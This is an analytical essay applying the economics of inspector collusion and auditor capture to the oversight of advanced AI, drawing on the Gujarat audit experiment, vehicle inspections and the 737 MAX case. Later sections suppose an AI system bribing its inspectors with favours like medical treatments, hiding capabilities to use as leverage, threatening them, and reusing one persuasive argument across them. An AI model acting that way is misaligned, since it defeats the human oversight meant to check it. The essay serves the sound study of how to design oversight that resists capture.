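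Suppose three inspectors all hold the proof of sand, and the town offers one reward of 20, which it divides among those who report. If all three report, each gets just under 7, but an inspector who reports alone gets the whole 20. The contractor has to silence all of them, and each will compare his offer with the 20 she could collect by reporting alone. He must therefore deliver at least 20 to each, or 60 in total, which uses up his whole stake, while the town pays only 20.

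This example is illustrative, not a published scheme. With n inspectors, the necessary reward is kG/n. Inspectors find proof of sand in one inspection in ten, so the expected reward falls from $6,000 with one inspector to $3,000 with two and $2,000 with three. Adding a second inspector therefore saves money only if the inspector costs less than $3,000 a job, and adding a third only if the inspector costs less than $1,000.

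Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, find a way to promise a reward without having to pay it. Two inspectors hold the same proof and report at the same time. If their reports agree, the town pays each only her wage. If one shows the proof and the other claims to have found nothing, the town rewards the first and punishes the second. In the trench example, the contractor can deliver at most 30 to each inspector, so a reward and a penalty of 31 are enough. The table shows what an inspector gets on top of her wage if the contractor offers her 30.

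| | Her colleague reports the proof | Her colleague hides it |
|---|---|---|
| She reports the proof | 0 | 31 |
| She hides it | −1 | 30 |

Each inspector does better by reporting, whatever her colleague does, although both would gain if both took the bribe. Since both report, the town never pays the 31, and its only extra cost is the second wage. However, the town can't set the reward above the stake of 100, because the contractor could then gain by letting one inspector expose the other and splitting the reward with her.

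Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that cost is the main reason such schemes are rare, since a tax authority could hardly afford to send two auditors everywhere. They add that the inspectors must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people interact repeatedly. They think it reasonable to assume that a government or large company with many inspectors can keep two of them apart. Keeping inspectors apart might be much harder if only a few dozen people were qualified to inspect an advanced AI system.

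### When the inspectors make a pact

The shared reward fails if the three inspectors can make a binding agreement to stay silent. Together they give up only 20, and the contractor can deliver up to 60 in bribes. He could offer them 21 in total, which would cost him 35, and keep the other 65. To prevent this, the town would have to raise the reward to 60 again. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, similarly concludes that when two regulators coordinate their dealings with a firm, preventing bribery costs as much as it would with one.

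An informal pact is harder to keep. An inspector promised 7 could still report and collect 20, so she will stay silent only if breaking her word would lose her something else worth at least 13, such as future bribes or her colleagues' goodwill. The less the inspectors trust each other, the more the contractor has to pay them, until at 20 each they no longer need a pact.

The town may not know whether its inspectors have a pact. If it offers a reward of 20, it pays that reward when they have no pact and overpays the contractor by 100 when they do. Leaving wages aside, this is cheaper on average than a reward of 60 as long as the chance of a pact is below one half. If each hidden finding cost the town 1,000 instead of 100, the chance would have to be below about 4%.

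### Giving each inspector part of the evidence

Inspectors may also look for different things. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that dividing regulatory tasks and monitoring between several corruptible regulators can give each less discretion to misuse. Laffont gives a simple version in which two regulators run separate tests, and neither knows what the other has found. A regulator who hides her proof can sell her silence only if the other has found nothing, so she can't be sure of a bribe.

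Suppose two independent tests each have a 50% chance of proving that sandy ground is sand. An inspector who runs both finds proof on 75% of sandy sites and needs a reward of 60 for each proof she reports, or 45 per sandy site on average. If two inspectors run one test each, the town can pay an inspector 60 if only she reports proof, and nothing if both do. An inspector with proof then expects 30 from reporting it. She also expects 30 from hiding it, because half the time her colleague's report makes her silence worthless. Exactly one inspector finds proof on half of sandy sites, so the town pays 30 on average instead of 45.

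The saving depends on how often both find proof. In every row of the table, at least one test succeeds on 75% of sandy sites.

| Both tests find proof | Only one does | Average reward if one inspector runs both | Average reward if two run one each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 55% | 20% | 45 | 12 |
| 75% | 0% | 45 | 0 |

In the last row, the inspectors always hold the same evidence, as in Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme. The town pays no rewards, but it learns nothing new from the second test.

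Laffont finds that because rewards cost less, the town has less reason to reduce the contractor's stake. It therefore asks for more work on unproven rock, and a contractor on unproven sand keeps a larger surplus. However, the town must pay a second wage. Laffont also cites an argument that specialised regulators are easier to bribe. With independent tests, the saving would disappear if specialisation raised k from 0.6 to 0.9.

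Separation may also be hardest to maintain where it is most useful. Laffont and Meleu (2001) conclude in *Separation of Powers and Development* that it is worth more in developing countries but also costs more to put in place there, for the same reasons. In Laffont's version, one of those reasons is a high k, which makes bribery cheaper and collusion between the regulators more likely. An AI system that was good at both delivering favours and bringing inspectors together might present the same difficulty, although Laffont's model doesn't cover such a case.

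*Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* studies a reorganisation that divided one US maritime agency's duties between two agencies. It finds strong evidence that investors thought the split would hurt ocean carriers, and some evidence that industries with net exports benefited. This fits Laffont and Martimort's theory, but the paper measures what investors expected, not whether the new agencies were harder to capture.

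### Checking the first inspector's report

A second inspector costs less if she checks only some of the first one's reports. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who never collude but are expensive. It finds that under the best contract, the principal may send external auditors at random.

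In the trench example, the town might recheck one empty report in ten, using an outsider who always finds whatever the inspector found. Suppose it fines an inspector $200,000 for hiding proof, and the contractor pays her only if the concealment works. A bribe of $60,000 is then worth $54,000 to her on average, and the risk of the fine reduces this to $34,000. The town can therefore cut the reward from $60,000 to $34,000, which saves an average of $2,600 per job. Nine jobs in ten produce an empty report, so the town rechecks 9% of jobs and saves money overall if each recheck costs less than about $29,000.

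Punishing the contractor can have the opposite effect because, as Kofman and Lawarrée point out, a manager who faces a heavier punishment will offer a larger bribe to avoid it. If the town fined the contractor 50 as well as taking away his surplus of 100, his stake would be 150, and an inspector whom nobody rechecked would need a reward of 90.

An incorruptible outsider isn't always available. Kofman and Lawarrée's later paper gives the example of the US tax service, which isn't allowed to release tax returns outside the Treasury and so can hardly let outsiders investigate its auditors. If the second inspector is as corruptible as the first, she seems to need a third to watch her, and the third would need a fourth.

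One solution is to control what the inspectors know about their place in the sequence. When an inspector reports nothing, the town sometimes sends a second one and rewards her if she exposes the first. If both always know their positions, the contractor can afford to bribe them. The second demands the full reward, but the first accepts almost nothing because she expects him to buy the second's silence. If neither ever knows her position, each accepts less than the full reward, since she may be the first and have nobody to expose. The contractor can again afford to bribe both. Even a huge penalty doesn't prevent this, because neither inspector expects the other to report her.

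The town can stop this by sometimes telling the second inspector that she is second, without letting the contractor know whether it has. An inspector who knows she is second also knows that the first one lied, so she will demand a bribe as large as the reward. The contractor can't profitably offer that much once he has paid the first inspector. The first inspector therefore risks punishment and wants a larger bribe.

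Kofman and Lawarrée assume that side payments lose no value in transfer. With a stake of 100, their formulas imply that a reward of 81 and a penalty of 220 are enough if the town rechecks half of the empty reports and informs half of the second inspectors. The penalty might be a prison sentence, since few inspectors could pay a fine of that size.

Adding layers is less promising. Mookherjee describes a model by Datta in which inconsistent reports from successive layers of a firm expose collusion, but such inconsistencies become less likely as the firm grows. In a model by Tsumagari, supervisors work side by side with overlapping duties, so the employer can compare neighbouring supervisors' reports, and collusion doesn't limit the firm's size.

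### Inspectors who check each other

Letting two inspectors check each other gives them something to trade. Suppose each has made a mistake that would cost her 10 if it came out. If they could buy each other's silence only with payments that lose 40% of their value, a reward of 6 would persuade each to report the other. But they can instead agree to ignore each other's mistakes. Each then receives a favour worth the full 10 without paying anything, so the reward must rise to 10. The principal also has no payment to trace.

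*Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design* (Laffont and Meleu, 1997) shows that a principal can be worse off when two people who supervise each other know more about each other. One possible reason is that they can trade silence only when each knows something damaging about the other. If both have made mistakes and each discovers the other's one time in ten, they can trade in one case in a hundred, but if each discovers them half the time, they can trade in one case in four.

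The principal may do better to have only one inspector supervise the other, or to bring in a third person. Laffont and Meleu also find that letting the collusion happen is sometimes best.

### Requiring two approvals

Many organisations require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Its simplest purpose is to catch honest mistakes. Laffont, drawing on work by Sah and Stiglitz, compares requiring both people to approve with letting either approve alone. Suppose each of two auditors wrongly clears 10% of dangerous factories and wrongly fails 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

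| Rule | Dangerous factories cleared | Safe factories failed |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor decides | 10% | 20% |
| Both must clear the factory | 1% | 36% |
| Either can clear it | 19% | 4% |

If nine factories in ten are safe, then under Laffont's formula it is better to require both inspectors' approval only when clearing a dangerous factory does more than 16 times as much harm as clearing a safe one does good. Clearing a factory with a locked fire exit could easily do that much harm. Laffont also thinks joint approval suits questions that can threaten a society, such as public health and security.

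Requiring a second signature does less to prevent bribery. The briber has to satisfy two people, but if both earn a flat wage, neither loses anything by accepting. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), Jan Schikora found that requiring two people to decide together increased corrupt behaviour in a laboratory corruption game. His analysis of the messages the pairs exchanged suggests that profit was their main motive.

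The result doesn't contradict Kofman and Lawarrée, because their scheme forbids the inspectors to talk to each other and rewards each for exposing the other. Inspectors who decide jointly can usually talk, and usually aren't rewarded for exposing each other. A principal that wants protection from bribery as well as from mistakes could have the two inspectors report separately, and reward either one for revealing evidence the other hid.

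### Weaknesses that inspectors share

All these arrangements protect the principal less if a single cause can win over every inspector. Suppose the inspected party has a 10% chance of winning over any one inspector, and can keep the evidence hidden only by winning over all of them. With three inspectors and independent risks, it succeeds 0.1% of the time. But if half of each inspector's risk comes from a single cause that sways them all, it succeeds at least 5% of the time.

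| Number of inspectors | Chance that all fail if the risks are independent | Chance that all fail if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Adding inspectors beyond the second hardly helps. The principal would gain more from an inspector with different weaknesses, even one who was easier to win over. If the third inspector has a 30% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to why the others fail, the chance that all three fail drops from 5% to 1.6%.

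A single argument can easily lead several inspectors to make the same mistake. A contractor who bribes three inspectors has to pay three times, whereas an AI system can repeat an argument to a third inspector with almost no extra computation. If the inspectors trained together, use the same tools and read the same logs, the others may well miss an error that one misses. The system could also try several arguments on the first inspector and use the most successful one on the rest.

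A single offer can work in the same way if it benefits everyone. The shared reward of 20 deters the contractor because delivering 20 to each of three people would cost him 100. But suppose he could spend 35 on a footpath past their houses that each of them valued at 20, and would build it only if nobody reported him. No inspector would gain by reporting alone, and the contractor would keep 65. In effect, k has risen from 0.6 to about 1.7. An AI system might similarly offer a medical discovery that every inspector wanted for her family.

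The principal can reduce the risk that the inspectors all fail together by choosing people with different training and employers and giving them different tools. It can also have them question the system separately and write down their conclusions before they confer. Separating them makes a pact harder and stops one persuaded inspector from persuading the others, but it doesn't help if each would fall for the same argument on her own.

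Some of the inspectors may be AI systems. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the methods people use against collusion into five groups: sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. They then consider how each might work on AI agents that collude with one another. They also discuss human overseers, such as independent monitors who sit in on procurement meetings. Most of their recommendations for AI agents are still proposals.

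On shared weaknesses, they warn mainly that agents running on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same strategy, even without an agreement. They recommend using different designs, training methods and developers, and cite an experiment by Keppo and co-authors in which using more language-model agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. By the same reasoning, three AI inspectors running on one model may be little better than a single inspector, especially if the system they inspect also runs on that model.

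Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a partly different view of the situation, hiding the agents' identities from one another, and limiting their messages to what the task needs. The team that trains the agents to perform well should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Agents that can't talk freely may do their legitimate work less well, and they may still find a way to signal, for instance through the timing or order of their actions.

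Penalties may work less well on AI inspectors than on people. Kofman and Lawarrée's schemes rely on punishing an inspector who lies, but a developer can alter a sanctioned model slightly and release it under a new name. It may also be unclear whether the inspectors colluded. Idowu and colleagues note that agents with similar training data or designs can behave alike without coordinating, so matching reports from AI inspectors are weak evidence that the inspectors made a secret deal or that the reports are correct.

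## Who appoints and pays the inspector

Extra inspectors protect the principal only if the inspected party can't choose among them. Suppose one auditor in ten is willing to slant a report. If a clothing brand sends three auditors to a factory, the factory owner needs all three to be willing, which happens about once in a thousand audits. If the brand tells him to hire his own auditor from a market of ten, he needs only one, and the chance that at least one of the ten is willing is 65%.

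In commercial audits, the inspected party usually chooses the inspector, pays her and decides whether to use her again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

### Repeat business as a legal bribe

Suppose the factory owner pays his auditor $10,000 a year, of which $4,000 is her profit, and she expects to keep his business for ten more years. If he would replace her after a bad report, writing an honest one would cost her $40,000 in profit, and the brand would have to offer her that much to make up for it.

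The owner doesn't need to propose a deal or hide a payment, and he can legally change auditors. He has to buy an audit from someone, so giving this auditor $40,000 in profit costs him nothing extra. The value delivered per unit spent, k, therefore has no upper limit, but the owner can still offer only as much as his business is worth to the auditor.

An auditor also gains by becoming known as lenient, since this attracts other clients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the grades, but securities backed by risky mortgages often carried the top grade.

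### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a certificate from the board, renewed every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate.

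Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but properly collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. An honest auditor charging $480 would have lost money, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the samples.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit, and randomly chose about half for the new rules, which applied in 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

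- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

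Unlike a reward per finding, accuracy pay gives an auditor no reason to invent violations.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. They had not told the auditors that this might happen. These back-checks found that 56% of pollutant readings were within the legal limits. The auditors had reported about 85%, so 29% of all readings falsely showed compliance. Under the new rules, about 5% did.

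The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. The table shows how often readings for dust and soot from boiler chimneys were between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The second row suggests that some assigned auditors still made up readings.

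About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also emitting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of this reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, which is still statistically significant.

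The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained above the limit. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly where the principal was ready to act on the reports.

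Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The auditors' fees came from money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into a common fund.

### Which part of the reform worked

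The experiment introduced its changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have achieved much alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor might still invent the numbers.

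The evidence on the separate parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution reported by assigned auditors jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, although actual pollution at their plants seemed to be falling. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, though something else may have changed at the same time. Back-checks may have had a separate effect, since recently back-checked auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system.

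Higher pay alone probably can't explain the results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more than the old practice, while the average fee rose by only about $420. An assigned auditor who made up the readings would typically have earned more than one who took them, if nobody checked.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people.

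### When customers can go elsewhere

Vehicle inspections show more clearly what happens when the inspected party can choose the inspector. In New York State, private garages test cars for the government, and many also repair them. A driver who passes may come back for repairs worth thousands of dollars a year, so a garage has a reason to be lenient even if the test fee is fixed. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compares this to Tirole's model, with the state as principal, the garage as inspector and the repair business as the side payment.

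"Customer-Driven Misconduct: How Competition Corrupts Business Practices" analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers and could not attract more by lowering prices, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

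In New York, one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 93%, according to Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*. They think the effect was small because most New York drivers could already choose among several garages.

In Chile, by contrast, about half of the local markets that Barahona and colleagues studied had only one inspection company. The government decides through public tenders how many companies may operate in each market and what they may charge. In data on more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, the chance that a car passed at the existing company rose by nearly ten percentage points when a competitor arrived. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so the company rejected half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began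 to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, perhaps because companies wanted to become known for easy passes. The effect was largest where the existing company had been a monopoly.

The Gujarat experiment left open whether inspectors are lenient because the inspected party pays them or because it chooses them. Chilean drivers pay the station whether or not it has a competitor, so the extra leniency where stations compete seems to come from drivers' freedom to go elsewhere. Barahona and colleagues propose giving each market to a single company, or assigning each driver to a station and charging those who switch.

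A monopoly may be less effective where clients are few and large. A station with thousands of drivers loses little by annoying one of them, but an auditor with only one client depends on that client even if it can't hire another auditor, because the client can still offer other work, a job or a bribe.

Air pollution rose by about 20% in the Chilean markets that gained a competitor, but traffic accidents did not measurably increase, even though stations also passed more cars in safety checks. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learn about worn brakes even when the station passes the car, and then get them repaired or drive more carefully. False certificates may therefore do the most damage when the danger is to people other than the driver.

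### Inspectors on the firm's own payroll

An inspector depends most on the firm she inspects when it employs her. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new designs on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to do it all. Boeing employed some of these authorised representatives while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX airliner. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

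In September 2020, the US House transportation committee published its finding that several authorised representatives knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the system, a delay that could be catastrophic in flight. They did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

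Replacing the representatives Boeing employed with government employees might not have been enough, because Boeing also kept information about MCAS from the FAA's own staff. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. A law of December 2020 required the FAA to approve each representative and introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work, but the manufacturer still employed them.

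### Who evaluates AI systems today

Outside evaluators of advanced AI systems also usually depend on the developer. Kalkar and colleagues report that most evaluations happen because a developer agrees to them, or commissions and pays for them. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators may see and demanded results at very short notice. A deadline too short for the work may have the same effect as Gujarat's low fees, because an evaluator has to skip part of the work to meet it.

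In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an evaluation takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

Access to models can influence an evaluator much as a fee would. An evaluator that accepts no money from a developer still needs access to its model, and may worry that it will lose access to the next one if its report is harsh. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the funding, computing power or model access never had more than partial independence.

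The developer is therefore the party most able to capture these evaluators today. It can offer fees, access and jobs, and it has a motive, since a bad report could delay a product or bring in a regulator. The AI system does not hire anyone or sign contracts, so in these models the developer is the inspected party, like a factory owner, and its system is more like the factory.

A developer also has reasons to want the truth, since a dangerous system could damage its business. But like the driver with worn brakes, it may learn about the danger privately and still prefer a reassuring certificate. An evaluator could then be frank with the developer and vague in public, so good private advice would not show that the published report was reliable.

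In September 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe the evaluators' privileges as "employee-like", with access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations.

These evaluators should see more than an outsider, so it is harder to mislead them by withholding evidence. But the developer still chooses them, and they will work every day beside the people whose decisions they assess. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators already share professional and social circles with developers' staff and hold similar ideas about which risks matter.

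There is also a dispute over which findings should become public, according to a Reuters report of 13 October that Kalkar and colleagues cite. Two days later, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a promise Kalkar and colleagues consider vague. A developer that can block publication can keep findings from the public without bribing the evaluator.

### New laws on AI auditors

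Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. SB 315, a July 2026 law, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an independent audit covering catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but that the law does not specify an authority to approve them. If financial independence rules out only shares and loans, an auditor who gets most of her income from one developer's fees could still qualify.

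California passed two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 lets organisations apply for official status as independent verification organisations, which assess whether an AI system meets set standards. The law doesn't require developers to use one.

The Gujarat results suggest that approving auditors will not be enough. Every auditor in that study held a certificate from the board, and the same audit firms reported less honestly when the plant had hired them. A register can exclude unqualified auditors and make it easier to ban dishonest ones, but it doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor on it.

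Some laws may also increase what a developer gains from a favourable report. A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 sets up a pilot programme with up to five verification organisations and lets companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A favourable report could therefore be very valuable to a company facing a large lawsuit.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Under that draft, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. A developer might then need to influence only one judgement to avoid any consequences.

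### Proposals for independent appointment

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and developers to use standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry. They don't settle on a replacement for payment by the audited company, but say alternatives need urgent study. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

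The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues is closer to the Gujarat system. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and its administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not propose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. They could not sell advice to the companies they assess. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and an evaluator who did not get enough evidence could report that as a finding.

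The fees need to be compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove content. Meta funds it through a separate trust that started with $130 million, but the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta adds more money. US drug companies, by contrast, have to pay fees that fund the government's review of their products.

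The table compares these schemes with the Gujarat experiment, based on Kalkar and colleagues' account of the pledges and laws. A dash means the feature is not mentioned in the account or proposal.

| Scheme | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays her | Repeat checks by others | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | 20% of readings | Yes, in the second year |
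| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer, in Anthropic's case | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | – | – |
| California AB 1405 | – | – | – | – |
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms to prevent shopping | Alternatives to be explored | Supervision of auditors | – |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Fund administrator, from competing bids | Compulsory common fund | Reviews of a random sample, and money for repeat tests | No, but good reviews help win later work |

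A common fund removes the developer's power to dismiss an evaluator, but gives whoever runs the fund a great deal of influence. Developers would have a reason to try to sway that person, as industries do with their regulators. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to keep both developers and evaluators out of the fund's management and have a public body approve its budget.

### Whether back-checks would work on AI audits

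Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two people could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. AI evaluators have few methods that reliable. If a second evaluator disagreed with the first about whether a system was likely to deceive its users, it might be unclear who was right. Paying for agreement could then encourage each evaluator to give the answer they expected the other to give.

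The number of reports each auditor writes also matters. If somebody rechecks one report in five, an auditor with ten clients has an 89% chance that at least one of her reports is rechecked. An AI auditor who writes one report a year has only a 20% chance. With so few developers to audit, a principal could probably afford to recheck every report.

Planted faults might be a more definite test. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing proficiency tests into evaluators' normal work, so that they don't know which cases are real. A principal could give an evaluator a model with a hidden flaw and pay her for finding it.

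This would extend the published proposals, but it has a weakness. Usually only the developer can build the flawed model. If the developer told the evaluator where to find the flaw, she could earn the bonus and still be lenient about the real system.

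## Bribes and threats beyond any human's means

Independent appointment does not stop an AI system from offering the inspector a bribe. To guard against this, the principal still relies on the condition r ≥ kG, which requires the inspector's reward to at least match the largest bribe that can reach her. In the examples so far, the principal could raise the reward as much as necessary.

### A ceiling on the reward

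Suppose the principal can pay at most 60 for a piece of evidence (in thousands of dollars, as before). This limit may come from its budget or from the risk that a larger reward would lead inspectors to invent evidence.

With k at 0.6, a reward of 60 prevents bribery as long as the stake is no more than 100. Above 100, the inspected party can outbid the principal. In general, the largest stake at which a reward can prevent bribery is the reward ceiling divided by k.

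| Transfer efficiency (k) | Largest stake a reward of 60 can withstand |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 5 | 12 |

A penalty for taking bribes also raises this limit, but only by a fixed amount. If an inspector who takes a bribe expects to lose 30 on average through fines or dismissal, the limit at a k of 0.6 rises from 100 to 150. Cutting k to 0.06 instead raises the limit to 1,000. When the inspected party has a very large stake, the principal will probably achieve more by making bribes harder to deliver.

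One way to do this is to isolate the inspectors. If the system can reach them only over a recorded channel, it needs a go-between, who will want a share and may talk. The principal can also require inspectors to hold their money in traceable accounts, and can keep checking their finances and jobs for some years after they leave. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) note in *Plata o Plomo?* that lax accounting standards and unreliable auditing firms make bribes cheaper to pay.

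The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose k starts at 0.6. If a go-between keeps half of every bribe, k falls to 0.3. If later checks also confiscate four bribes in five, the inspector keeps on average a fifth of what the go-between passes on, and k falls to 0.06.

### Favours worth more than they cost

The usual assumption that k is below one, which Vafaï also makes, suits money better than favours that nobody could buy. The published models don't cover such favours from a superhuman system, so the rest of this argument extends those models.

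Suppose an inspector's child has a disease that no doctor can treat, and the system can work out a treatment using $1,000 of computing. If she values the treatment at $2 million, k is 2,000, and a $60,000 reward fails once the stake exceeds $30. Cutting k to a tenth would raise that limit only to $300. For any realistic stake, the reward would have to match the value she places on the best thing the system could give her.

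If a system bribes an inspector with a treatment for a sick relative, tracing her assets won't help, because the treatment never passes through a bank account. The principal could openly ask the system for the treatment and give it to everyone who needs it, so that the inspector would get it whatever she reported. But a system that planned to use the treatment as a bribe would have a reason to hide that it could produce it. The principal could also avoid hiring people with sick relatives, but an inspector's child may fall ill after she takes the job.

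The inspector has some reason to hesitate. She can't easily tell whether the treatment will work, and once she has filed a false report, the system may no longer need to provide it. The system could reassure her by giving her enough of the treatment to produce a visible improvement and holding back the rest.

If the principal asks an inspector and the inspected party about each other, the two can trade good reports, just as inspectors who check each other can trade silence. Leppamaki (1997), in *An Economic Theory of Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing in Organisations*, shows that the principal is sometimes better off not asking the agent about the supervisor, because the agent then has no favour to offer in return. If a developer let an AI system rate its own inspectors, the system could offer them good ratings in exchange for good reports.

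### Threats

Dal Bó and his co-authors take their title, which means "silver or lead?", from a message that drug cartels sent to Colombian officials. In their model, a pressure group offers an official a bribe, b, and threatens to do him harm, p, if he refuses. If a corrupt deal costs him c, for instance in conscience or the risk of detection, he accepts when

b ≥ c − p.

The threat therefore replaces part of the bribe. In the model, the first small amount of either costs almost nothing, so a group that tries to influence officials always uses both. The option of threats also makes it worthwhile for some groups that could not have afforded bribes alone to start trying to influence officials.

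An inspector's cost of accepting includes the reward she gives up, so with threats the condition for honesty becomes

r ≥ kG + p.

If the reward is capped at 60 and k is 0.6, a threat that the inspector would pay 30 to avoid cuts the largest manageable stake from 100 to 50. If she would pay more than 60 to avoid it, no reward under the cap is enough, even if k is zero. Isolation that only stops bribes from reaching her would then be useless, and the principal would have to protect her from the threatened harm.

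Threats can work with very little violence when people believe them. Dal Bó and colleagues describe a campaign that the Colombian guerrilla group FARC began in June 2002, demanding the resignation of 463 mayors. Within two months, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

In the model, some officials can't accept a deal, and the group bears the burden of carrying out its threat against them. If only one official in ten can accept, the group punishes nine for every favour it gets. For an AI system, carrying out a threat might also reveal that it could reach people outside its recorded channel, which could damage it more than the original evidence would. This risk would be smaller for a system that could hide its part in the harm.

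Threats also affect who takes the job. In the model, a threat of size p leaves an official worse off by p whether he gives in or not. If the post pays 100 and the threat is 30, nobody who could earn more than 70 elsewhere will apply. Bribes alone don't have this effect, because an official can refuse them without losing anything. The government could pay more to attract better people, but Dal Bó and colleagues point out that violence might make the necessary wage very large. The government may do better to limit what groups can gain by influencing officials.

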